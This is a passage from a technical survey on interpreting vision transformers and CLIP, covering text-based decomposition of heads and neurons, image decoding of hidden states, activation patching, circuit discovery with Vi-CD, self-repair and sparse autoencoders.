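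Gandelsman and colleagues described a neuron by writing its direction as a sparse sum of text vectors. For one neuron, this gave "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and they concluded that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic. The examples don't clearly show this, since another neuron's texts, "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", could all relate to winter. An algorithm that has to build a vector from up to 128 texts will also tend to include some unrelated ones, whatever the vector represents.

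The descriptions do have some predictive power. The researchers tested this by finding words that a neuron associates with a wrong class and having an image generator add the corresponding objects to a picture. On average, between 5 and 23 of the 100 pictures made for each pair of classes fooled CLIP, compared with about one or fewer when the words were chosen with random neurons. The second-order effect still leaves out how a neuron changes where later heads attend and how it affects other neurons.

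### ViTs without a text encoder

DINO and supervised ViTs have no text encoder, so their components' contributions have to be translated into CLIP's space before text can describe them. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) does this in two steps. In the first, a program works backwards from the model's output through its recorded computations, splitting every linear operation into its parts and stopping at nonlinear ones. This gives the direct contribution $c_i$ of each component, even in Swin and MaxViT, whose windowed attention and merged patches would otherwise require a new derivation.

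The second step learns one linear map $f_i$ per component, so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's vector $z$ for the same image:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_N}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top}f_i - I\rVert_F .$$

The second term pushes each map towards a rotation, which preserves lengths. Without it, a map could shrink a component's main feature and enlarge a minor one, and the resulting phrases would misrepresent the component. Training needs images but no labels.

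The translation can be checked on DeiT, a supervised ViT, because TextSpan can use the rows of DeiT's class matrix as phrases. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the top ten classes from that matrix with the top ten after translation into CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the rotation term and 8% with one map for all components. Chance would be about 1%, and near misses such as a related piece of furniture didn't count. Even so, most class names differed, so a translated phrase list is a rough guide to a component's role.

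The components did not each have a distinct role. Many components shared the same feature, and in Swin and MaxViT, single components responded weakly to any given feature but encoded it well together. Each component was therefore scored for every feature. For "location", the score is the correlation between the component's contribution and the whole image vector, after both are projected onto phrases such as "beach" and "forest".

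Removing the ten components most specific to location raised the worst-group accuracy on their version of Waterbirds in all six models (from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, for example). Here too, a comparison with random components would show how much of the gain is due to the scores. They also compared images using only selected components in the model's original space, without CLIP. For a handbag with a leopard print, using "pattern" components returned images of leopards, while using "fabric" components returned other glossy bags. This suggests that the translation into CLIP's space didn't create the specialisation. But they adjusted the number of components for each image, so these examples show what is possible and may not be typical.

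The contributions were also spread across more layers in some models than in others. Averaging out the last few layers soon reduced accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In the models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been averaged out. Looking only at the last four layers, which works for CLIP, would therefore miss much of what DeiT does.

### Decoding hidden states into pictures

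Phrases can be avoided altogether by feeding hidden states to an image generator. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, developed this for text. In a text-to-image system, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and these guide a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Diffusion Lens takes the encoder's hidden states $h^{\ell}$ from an earlier layer, applies the final LayerNorm and generates a picture from the result:

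$$\text{picture} = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})\big).$$

The Diffusion Lens is the logit lens with an image generator in place of the output matrix. In Deep Floyd's text encoder, the prompt "a cow" produced an image of a cow by layer 8, while "a pink snail and an orange donut" produced a correct image only at the final layer, 24. Early layers often gave the right objects in the wrong relation, such as a cake decorated with a cloud for "a cake on a cloud".

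*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to images. This requires a generator that accepts an image encoder's output, so the study used Kandinsky 2.2, which works with a 48-block CLIP ViT. Decoding the residual stream worked, but the pictures began to resemble the input only around block 30, whereas in the text encoders they had been meaningful almost from the start.

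Decoding single heads mostly failed. A few heads in the last blocks gave sensible pictures, such as a snake, but many heads and MLPs produced similar pictures unrelated to the input. A likely reason is that one head's output is a small part of a sum of several hundred vectors. LayerNorm scales it up to full size, so the generator receives a vector unlike any it was trained on. Any part of the head's output that is the same for every image would also dominate the picture.

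Takatsuki and colleagues' solution, the Diffusion Steering Lens, exaggerates what is specific to one image:

1. Run the encoder on the image and save the head's output $x$.
2. Run it on an image of random noise, and save the same head's output $x^*$ and the outputs of all later heads and MLPs.
3. Run the noise image again, replacing the head's output with $x^* + \alpha(x-x^*)$, where $\alpha=100$.
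4. During this run, hold every later head and MLP at its saved output, so that they can't react to the change.
5. Give the encoder's final output to the generator.

Because of step 4, the change reaches the end only through the residual stream. If $s^*$ is the final state for the noise image, the new final state is simply

$$s = s^* + \alpha\,(x-x^*).$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the picture depends less on $s^*$ and more on $x-x^*$. Much of the improvement over Diffusion Lens may therefore come from subtracting what the head outputs for noise. The pictures were stable when $\alpha$ was above 10 and noisy when it was lower.

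### Two tests of the pictures

Takatsuki and colleagues first tested whether heads whose pictures resemble the input matter more to the encoder's output. They removed heads one at a time and measured how much the output changed. Removing heads whose pictures were more similar to the input tended to change the output more, though this relation was weaker for Diffusion Lens. Some heads with pictures very similar to the input made little difference when removed, possibly because of self-repair.

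For the second test, they pasted a flower onto ImageNet photos and used a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, to judge whether a flower was clearly the main subject of each head's picture. They then removed the heads that passed, starting from the last block. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photo, almost as far as when they chose heads directly by the effect of removing them. Removing equal numbers of other heads from the same blocks moved the output back less. Results were similar for pasted cars, clocks, fences and Santa figures.

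The second test is stronger because it checks the content of the pictures. But its random baseline was rather easy to beat because it sampled only heads whose pictures had failed the flower test. A sample from all heads would have included some of the right ones. Both tests also used only eight ImageNet images and one encoder. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that multiplying a difference by 100 may change its content, and that the generator can add its own artefacts.

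### Words or pictures

TextSpan can describe a head accurately only if its pool contains a suitable phrase and CLIP's text encoder represents that phrase well. The encoder learned from captions, in which objects and places appear far more often than, say, the angle of an edge. If a head responds to something that rarely appears in captions, TextSpan will still return the best phrases available, and these may appear to describe the head's role. Comparing the variance they explain with the variance random directions explain would help identify such cases.

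Pictures can show properties that no phrase describes, but a generator has to produce a complete, plausible scene. If a head adds only "red", the picture might show a red car, even though the car came from the generator. Generating several pictures from different starting noise and keeping only what they share should remove some of these additions, but not a bias that affects every picture, such as a tendency to centre objects.

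Text is the better starting point for most analyses. It summarises a head over thousands of images, while each picture shows one head on one image. Text scores can also be compared across heads without a judge. Text is available for more models, since the translation into CLIP's space needs only unlabelled images, whereas few encoders come with a matching generator. *Head Pursuit* (2025) used a related method on the language model in LLaVA, where removing the selected heads disrupted image classification. Pictures are most useful for heads whose phrases make no sense together, like head 3 of block 21, although nobody has yet checked whether text and pictures agree on the same heads.

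## Testing causes by swapping activations

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on what a head writes, which phrases and pictures describing the head's output can't show. The analyst runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The procedure doesn't require a vocabulary or text encoder, so code written for language models works on a ViT with few changes. Choosing the second input is much harder for images. Changing one word turns a sentence about Paris into one about Rome, whereas removing a zebra from a photo means changing dozens of patches and deciding what to put there instead.

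### One swap, with numbers

Suppose an analyst wants to know which parts of a ViT help it recognise a zebra.

1. Clean run: run the model on a photo of a zebra, and save its activations and the zebra logit.
2. Corrupted run: run it on the same photo without the zebra, and record the zebra logit again.
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. This could be the output of one head, or the state of one token after block 6. The later layers then compute as usual.
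4. Compare the three logits.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, express the result as the share of the gap that the swap restores:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the zebra logit is 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 10 in the patched run, then $\Gamma = 6/8 = 0.75$. $\Gamma$ can fall below 0 if the swap lowers the logit further, or exceed 1 if the swap raises it past its clean value, and clipping would hide both cases. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted logits are close. With logits of 5 and 4.8, a stray increase of 0.2 would look like a complete recovery, so it makes sense to drop pairs in which the corruption hardly changed the output.

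The analyst can also start from the clean run and insert a corrupted activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and calls the version above denoising. Denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising finds activations that are necessary for it. The two can disagree completely, as a model with two stripe-detecting heads shows:

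| How the model uses the heads | Restore one head (denoising) | Corrupt one head (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Full effect | No effect |
| It needs both heads | No effect | Full effect |

The apparent effect of a swap also depends on which output is measured. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) switched from logits to accuracy for its ViT experiments because LayerNorm can suppress a difference in logits that still affects the decision. Accuracy is coarser, though, since a swap that almost changes the predicted class scores the same as one that does nothing. Both measures can be reported from the same runs.

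### Precedents in language models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this method, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", so that GPT-2 XL no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token had a large effect on the output, mostly through the MLPs.

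In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) traced a whole computation in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". Using path patching, which swaps only what one component passes to another, they found 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name and copy the other one. A subset of components or connections that reproduces one behaviour is called a circuit. A circuit is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when only the circuit is left working.

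Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with a program called ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC as repeatedly removing the connections with the smallest effect under activation patching. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a span of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

Testing thousands of connections one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with a gradient. For an activation $a$ and an output score $s$, attribution patching uses

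$$\Delta s \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), edge attribution patching (EAP), the version for connections, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together. It estimates each connection's effect by assuming that the output changes linearly. Suppose $s = \max(0, a-1)$, with $a = 0$ in the corrupted run and $a = 3$ in the clean one. The true effect is 2. The gradient is 0 at the corrupted value and 1 at the clean value, so multiplying by the change in $a$ gives estimates of 0 and 3. EAP-IG refines this by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. If $a$ grows evenly along the way, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest. The average is 2/3, which gives the correct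 estimate of 2.

The forum post *Attribution Patching* recommends using the method to explore and generate hypotheses, then checking them with more rigorous tests. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) shows why this checking is needed. In one model that controls a robot from images and instructions, it found a correlation of only 0.089 between the estimated and true effects. For one type of change to the instructions, the estimate was large and positive, but real patching gave a negative effect.

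### Four ways to corrupt an image

In these text experiments, the corruption changes a few known tokens and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. An object in a photo covers many patches instead of having its own token. Its surroundings often reveal what it is, and after one block of attention, neighbouring patches may also hold information about it. Researchers have tried several kinds of corruption, and each tests something different.

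| Corruption | What it removes | What a large effect then means |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Object, background and texture together | The activation holds something useful about the image, perhaps not about the object |
| A blank image or blank patches | All content, leaving an input unlike the training images | The activation suggests the class even without a scene around it |
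| Inpainting | The object, with plausible background in its place | The activation carries evidence from the object |
| A paired image | One object, attribute or relation | The activation carries information about that difference |

Adding **noise** to the image is the closest copy of Meng and colleagues' procedure, but it suits questions about objects poorly. Kumar S and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 100 images, gave CLIP phrases such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and restored one token in one layer at a time. The correlation between a token's effect on CLIP's score and its patch's overlap with the object was 0.062. They concluded that the tokens that drive the score often lie outside the object. This is partly expected, because the noise also destroyed the background, and restoring any informative part of the scene can raise the score.

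The overlap measure is also flawed because it can give a low score to a patch entirely inside the object's box. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch inside a box of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. The main example is a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which could be a patch in the middle of the target. Several other influential tokens had no overlap, so the conclusion may still be partly right. Measuring the share of each patch inside the box would be a better test.

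The results also vary with the type of corruption. In a repeat of the experiment on larger models that combine images and text, the correlation in LLaVA-NeXT went from 0.042 with diffusion noise to −0.022 with blur. In Qwen-2.5, the same change raised the average effect of the most influential token from 0.54 to 0.80. Researchers who test only one type of corruption can't tell whether their results reflect the model or the corruption.

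*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) inserts the states of a single patch from a real photo into the model's run on a blank image, which contains no evidence for any class. The class score that [CLS] then produces is the measure of that patch's importance. Because one token often transferred too little information, the method also inserts the states of its immediate neighbours. It stops inserting states after two thirds of the layers, because patches attend increasingly to things outside their own object after the middle of the network.

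The resulting maps did well in a test that hides or reveals pixels in order of importance. On a ViT-L/16 they scored 30.8, compared with 22.8 for the next best method and −11.6 for attention rollout. On DeiT3, one of the four models, a gradient method did better (35.8 compared with 33.3). The inserted states come from an ordinary photo, but [CLS] reads them against a background that no training image had. A high score for a patch therefore shows that the patch by itself can suggest the class, which isn't quite the same as how much it contributed to the prediction for the original photo. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a milder version, replacing all image tokens in a multimodal model with an average embedding, which keeps the statistics closer to normal.

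**Inpainting** removes only the object, and an image generator fills the hole with something plausible, so the input stays close to ordinary photos. The background is the same in both runs, so the comparison leaves out the background's effect. This helps when studying how a ViT recognises a boat from its shape. But if the model also uses the water, as Vilas and colleagues' results suggest, inpainting can't reveal the pathway that does so. The generator may also leave traces that the model detects.

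**Paired images** are the closest visual equivalent to swapping one word in a sentence. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) uses image pairs, such as a puppy and a goat, instead of adding noise, and *V-SEAM* (2025) edits single objects, attributes or relations. Pairs work best when everything else in the image stays in place. If the puppy and the goat stand in different positions, copying the activation from one patch may insert information about an ear where the other photo shows grass.

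Even with a good pair, the analyst has to decide which tokens to swap. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed a multimodal model two coloured squares and asked about their order. Swapping only the tokens on the squares was not enough to transfer the order. The answer changed at once when the strips of background around the squares were swapped too, because information about an object's position had spread to patches that don't show the object.

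### When patch tokens stop mattering

Paired images have shown most clearly how a ViT's answer moves from the patches to [CLS]. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty background, and it reached 100% accuracy. Every shape filled one or three whole patches, so the researchers could add or remove a shape without changing the rest of the image. For example, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and its partner contained only the square.

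Inserting the rectangle's state into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, swapping the state of the square, which looked the same and sat in the same place in both images, also changed the answer to the count for the image the state came from. The square's token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image by those layers. This information was imprecise. With four objects in the clean image and one in the corrupted image, swapping the shared object's state raised the answer only to 2, and adding the other objects' states never restored it to 4. Swapping [CLS] changed the count only in the last layers.

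Probes gave almost the opposite result. They could decode the count from [CLS] with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, where swapping [CLS] had no effect. They reached that accuracy on object patches only in the final layers, where swapping those patches no longer mattered because they had little or no remaining chance to influence [CLS]. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into [CLS] in the middle layers, so after a swap the later blocks read from the unswapped patches and correct the count. The failed swap therefore shows only that [CLS] can't yet outweigh the patches, and the model may still use what [CLS] holds at that point.

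The same checkpoint and the same kind of drawing lie behind all 20 image pairs, so the exact layers may not carry over to photographs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did a related experiment on photos with misleading cues, such as a land background behind a water bird. They took the tokens that cover the cue and replaced them with the tokens from a matched image without it. Their score is the noising version of the normalised effect:

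$$W_\ell = \frac{z(x) - z_\ell^{\text{swapped}}}{z(x) - z(x_{\text{without cue}})},$$

where $z$ is the logit of the class the model originally predicted. A score of 1 means that the swap at layer $\ell$ does as much as removing the cue from the photo.

In ViT-B/16, the swap stopped working at a median of 57% of the network's depth, or about block 7 of 12. The middle half of the image pairs fell between 50% and 65%. The difference between the two runs had usually spread beyond the cue's own patches before that point. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that [CLS] receives its largest updates in the second half of a ViT, but [CLS] can't be the whole explanation, because the swap stopped working at 61% in a ResNet-50, which has no such token.

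These results limit what any patch-based experiment can show. If swapping an object's patches in block 10 has no effect, the object may still determine the answer through [CLS] or other patches. An analyst should swap [CLS] as well as the patches, at every layer, before concluding that a region doesn't matter.

### The graph behind Vi-CD

Swapping token states shows where information is, but not which components move it there. To identify those components, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vi-CD, an adaptation of ACDC to ViTs. Vi-CD selects edges, the connections between components, whereas earlier work on vision circuits had mostly selected neurons, channels or features.

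Because the residual stream is a sum, each attention head and MLP has an edge from every earlier component. An edge can be switched off without disabling the sender, by replacing the sender's contribution for that one receiver. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ writes for the clean image and $r_u(\tilde x)$ what it writes for the corrupted one, component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x)\big),$$

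where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the others.

Vi-CD simplifies the graph by giving the 12 heads of a block one shared attention-input node. The heads share their incoming edges but keep separate outgoing ones. In a model with 12 blocks of 12 heads, the stream before block $\ell$ contains the embedded image, $12(\ell-1)$ head outputs and $\ell-1$ MLP outputs, which makes $1 + 13(\ell-1)$ senders. Over the 12 blocks, the attention-input nodes therefore have $12 + 13\cdot 66 = 870$ incoming edges. The MLPs have another 870 from the same senders, plus 144 from the heads in their own blocks. The logits can receive edges from all 157 senders.

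| Edges into | With the shared node | With one input per head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 870 | 10,440 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 2,041 | 11,611 |

The shared node makes the graph 5.7 times smaller. (Giving every head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values would bring the total to 32,491 edges, the size of the graph ACDC searched in GPT-2 small.) However, the circuit can't show which of the 12 heads in a block uses an incoming signal, because an edge needed by one head is kept for all of them.

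### Pruning the graph

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 ImageNet photos that the model classified correctly. The corrupted versions came from ForAug, a dataset in which a program has cut out the main object and inpainted the hole. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with all the edges switched on.
2. Replace the contribution along one edge with its corrupted value, and measure the change in the target class's logit.
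3. If the change is smaller than a threshold, leave the edge switched off for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge until none are left.
5. Run the model with only the surviving edges switched on, and measure its accuracy.

The threshold differs by class and model, and was 0.055 for "zebra" in the supervised ViT-B. Step 5 is essential because 1,800 removals that each have very little effect could still add up to a large loss. It also uses a different measure from step 2, so the search can't pass simply by optimising the measure used in the test.

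The supervised ViT-B reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of its edges (about 200 of 2,041). EAP-IG, the strongest of the other methods, needed circuits about ten times larger for comparable accuracy. Plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The pattern was the same in OpenCLIP, with text vectors of class names as the output matrix. All the methods searched the same simplified graph, so the graph can't explain the difference between them.

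The accuracy figure covers only images of the target class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would also score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the OpenCLIP circuits of two classes, which could then tell those classes apart without further training. Running the zebra circuit on photos of horses would test this more directly. Although the circuit contains only 10% of the edges, the other 90% still carry information from the inpainted photo, including its real background. Random circuits of the same size performed much worse, so the background alone wasn't enough. The text refers to every ImageNet class, but the list of thresholds covers only 20, of which 12 are animals.

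Related classes had similar circuits in OpenCLIP. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared far more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit, which most closely matched the circuits for other guns. Nothing in the search favours such similarity, so this is good evidence that the circuits reflect something about how the model sorts images.

### Steering a model away from misleading text

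CLIP models can misclassify a photo because of writing on it. For example, a model may classify a photo of a dog as an espresso if the word "espresso" is on it. To find the circuit responsible, Żukowska and colleagues used photos with a word added as the clean inputs and the same photos without the word as the corrupted ones. They did this for 13 words that often caused OpenCLIP to make this error.

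For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without the text. This gave a direction $v$ for every patch. When the model processes a new image, they subtract the part of the component's output $h$ that points in this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\Big)\,v.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the maximum ensures that outputs pointing the other way stay unchanged.

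| Text on the photo | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy on photos with text | Accuracy on clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose a steering strength that cut successful attacks by about 90%, which makes the drop from 39.1% to 2.8% less surprising. The more important result is that the model lost little else at that strength, at least for text inside the picture. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit barely reduced successful attacks until it also damaged the model's accuracy, and at some settings it increased them.

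A second experiment shows why the comparison with random edges matters. On a benchmark that inserts words for weapons into captions, steering with the circuit for "assault rifle" reduced wrong matches from 11.7% to 5.2%. Steering random edges reduced them to 9.1%, so about 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

Steering also doesn't test the full circuit. It changes a component's output, so it supports the choice of components and directions more than the choice of individual connections. A stricter test would remove the text direction only along the circuit's connections and leave the same component's other connections unchanged.

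### Several circuits for one class

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different sets of 128 photos, they got different circuits. The overlap between two runs, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. For two circuits of 200 edges, that means 150 to 178 shared edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 20. Of all the edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class.

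They interpret the differences as real redundancy, with several overlapping subgraphs able to do the same job. Redundancy would make the search produce different circuits. Suppose edges A and B both carry the stripe signal and either alone is enough. If the search tests A first, removing A changes nothing, so the search drops it and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it drops B and keeps A. Both circuits are faithful, but neither shows that the model normally uses both edges.

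Sampling noise could produce the same pattern. Overlap rose steadily as the number of photos grew from 8 to 128, and it might have kept rising with more. An edge whose effect is close to the threshold will also appear in some runs and not in others, even if there is no backup route. Edges from attention heads were the least stable, which fits either explanation, since different photos may need different heads. One could distinguish the two explanations by switching off the edges found only in the first circuit, those found only in the second, and then both sets together. If redundancy is the cause, switching off both sets should do far more damage than the sum of the damage from switching off each one alone.

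The search order is a wider problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that components interact, so ranking them by their separate effects can miss mechanisms that appear only in tests of combinations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that the result depends on how researchers define the graph, select edges and measure faithfulness. A circuit from a single run is therefore weak evidence for any particular edge, and reporting how often each edge appears over many runs is safer.

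Leaving out unstable components seems to make circuits more consistent. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which builds circuits from components instead of edges, leaves out those whose membership changes when the dataset changes slightly. Its circuits overlapped more than ordinary ones in repeat searches on shifted versions of ImageNet classes.

Circuits also hold enough stable information to predict how models behave on new data. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) compared class circuits across image styles in 48 trained models. Its score is the average similarity of circuits for the same class minus the average similarity of circuits for different classes. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen style was 0.88, against 0.58 for CKA. The models came from four architectures, only one of them a ViT, so some of that correlation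 may reflect differences between architectures. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma et al., 2026) studied ViTs, and its two circuit measures tracked generalisation better than existing indicators by averages of 13.4% and 34.1%. Circuits that were pure noise couldn't predict generalisation, but a circuit can be useful for prediction even if individual edges in it are wrong.

### Self-repair after a swap

Redundancy can also arise during the experiment, through self-repair. In language models, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after an attention layer was removed, a later one contributed more to the answer. Some MLPs that normally counteract the removed layer also became weaker. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have trained them to compensate for missing parts.

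*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It compared each head's direct contribution to the logit with how far the logit fell when that head's output was replaced with its output on another input. If a head contributes 2 points and the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. The model compensated for many heads in later layers, but rarely completely.

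The evidence for self-repair in ViTs is less direct. Gandelsman and colleagues' experiments on CLIP's neurons suggest that it occurs. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that MaxViT lost very little accuracy when they averaged out its last four layers. This suggests that several layers hold the same information, but it doesn't show that any layer changed its output in response to the damage.

Analysts can measure self-repair in a supervised ViT with the tools already described. Direct logit attribution gives a head's direct contribution to a logit, and noising the head gives the actual drop in that logit. The difference measures repair by other components, provided the final LayerNorm's scale is held fixed at its clean value.

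Self-repair makes important components look dispensable when the analyst tests them one at a time. Vi-CD is less affected by this because it keeps removed edges off, so once it has removed one route, removing the backup too causes a visible loss. The circuit may contain the backup instead of the route the model normally uses, so a faithful circuit still doesn't completely describe the intact model.

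### What the search costs

Vi-CD has to test each edge at least once. With 2,041 edges and 128 photos, finding a single circuit takes about 261,000 passes of one image through the model. The stability tests used 20 circuits for each of ten classes, which comes to about 52 million passes. Without the shared attention node, that total would be almost six times as high. *APP* (2025) describes the amount of computation as a general obstacle to circuit discovery in language models too, and larger models make it worse because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of layers.

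The obvious remedy is to screen edges with gradients and patch only the promising ones. Vi-CD's results suggest that plain EAP is a poor screen for a ViT, because it ranks edges almost at random and so will discard important ones. EAP-IG is a better choice, with a lenient cutoff that keeps perhaps half of the edges. Patching a random sample of the discarded edges would then help estimate how many important ones the screen missed.

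A narrower question can require even fewer runs. Testing the 144 heads of ViT-B/16 one at a time takes 144 patched runs per image pair, while sweeping a single object's patches through all the blocks takes 12. These experiments are quick enough to repeat with two kinds of corruption and in both directions, and researchers often learn more about a model this way than from one large circuit found in a single setting. Researchers have also built ViT circuits from sparse features instead of heads and MLPs, which makes the nodes easier to name but requires training an extra network first.

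## Splitting hidden states into sparse features

Heads, MLPs and neurons are units defined by the architecture, and none is guaranteed to represent a single visual property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides alternative units, called features. It is a small extra network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary. It trains on hidden states alone, without labels, a class layer or a text encoder, so code written for GPT-2 runs on a ViT almost unchanged. However, an SAE always returns features, and many look meaningful whether or not the ViT uses anything like them.

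### More properties than dimensions

The method rests on superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in small artificial networks. A hidden state of ViT-B/16 has 768 entries, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. If the network tolerates slight overlaps, it can represent far more than 768 properties, since two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. The hidden state is then a sum

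$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg 768,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of property $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all properties on any one token.

An example with three properties in two dimensions shows why most strengths have to be zero. Let $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(-0.5,0.87)$ and $f_3=(-0.5,-0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 2, the state is $(2,0)$ and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the strengths exactly. If the first two are active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same step finds the right properties but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the state is zero and the strengths can't be recovered.

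Researchers still dispute whether single MLP neurons correspond to individual features closely enough to make sparse dictionaries unnecessary. The case for dictionaries is clearer in the residual stream, because no part of a ViT applies a nonlinear function to the stream's entries one at a time, so the architecture gives no reason to expect each entry to represent one feature.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

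The standard autoencoder for this purpose has one hidden layer, much wider than its input:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $z_j$ says how active feature $j$ is, and column $d_j$ of the decoder matrix is the direction that the feature contributes. Training minimises

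$$\mathcal L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term adds up all the activations and so penalises using many features at once. The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The penalty also shrinks the activations that stay above zero. Suppose a state contains one feature of true strength $a$ along a direction of length 1, and its activation is $z$. The loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. Every active feature therefore comes out too weak by $\lambda/2$, and features weaker than $\lambda/2$ get an activation of zero.

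Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with the TopK version. It keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the others to zero, and needs only the reconstruction error as its loss:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 .$$

The analyst now chooses the number of active features directly. For images, a drawback is that a patch of blank sky gets as many active features as a patch of crowded street. A variant called BatchTopK picks the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens.

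Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live features missed.

### Precedents in language models

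*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) showed that the method works on small language models. The features they found included ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. Cunningham and colleagues scored features automatically with GPT-4, which described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

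On average, features scored higher than single entries of the hidden state, random directions, and directions found by principal or independent component analysis. Individual scores varied a lot; the first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. By layer 4 the features did no better than independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives. Individual features could still have sensible effects. For example, removing one that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s".

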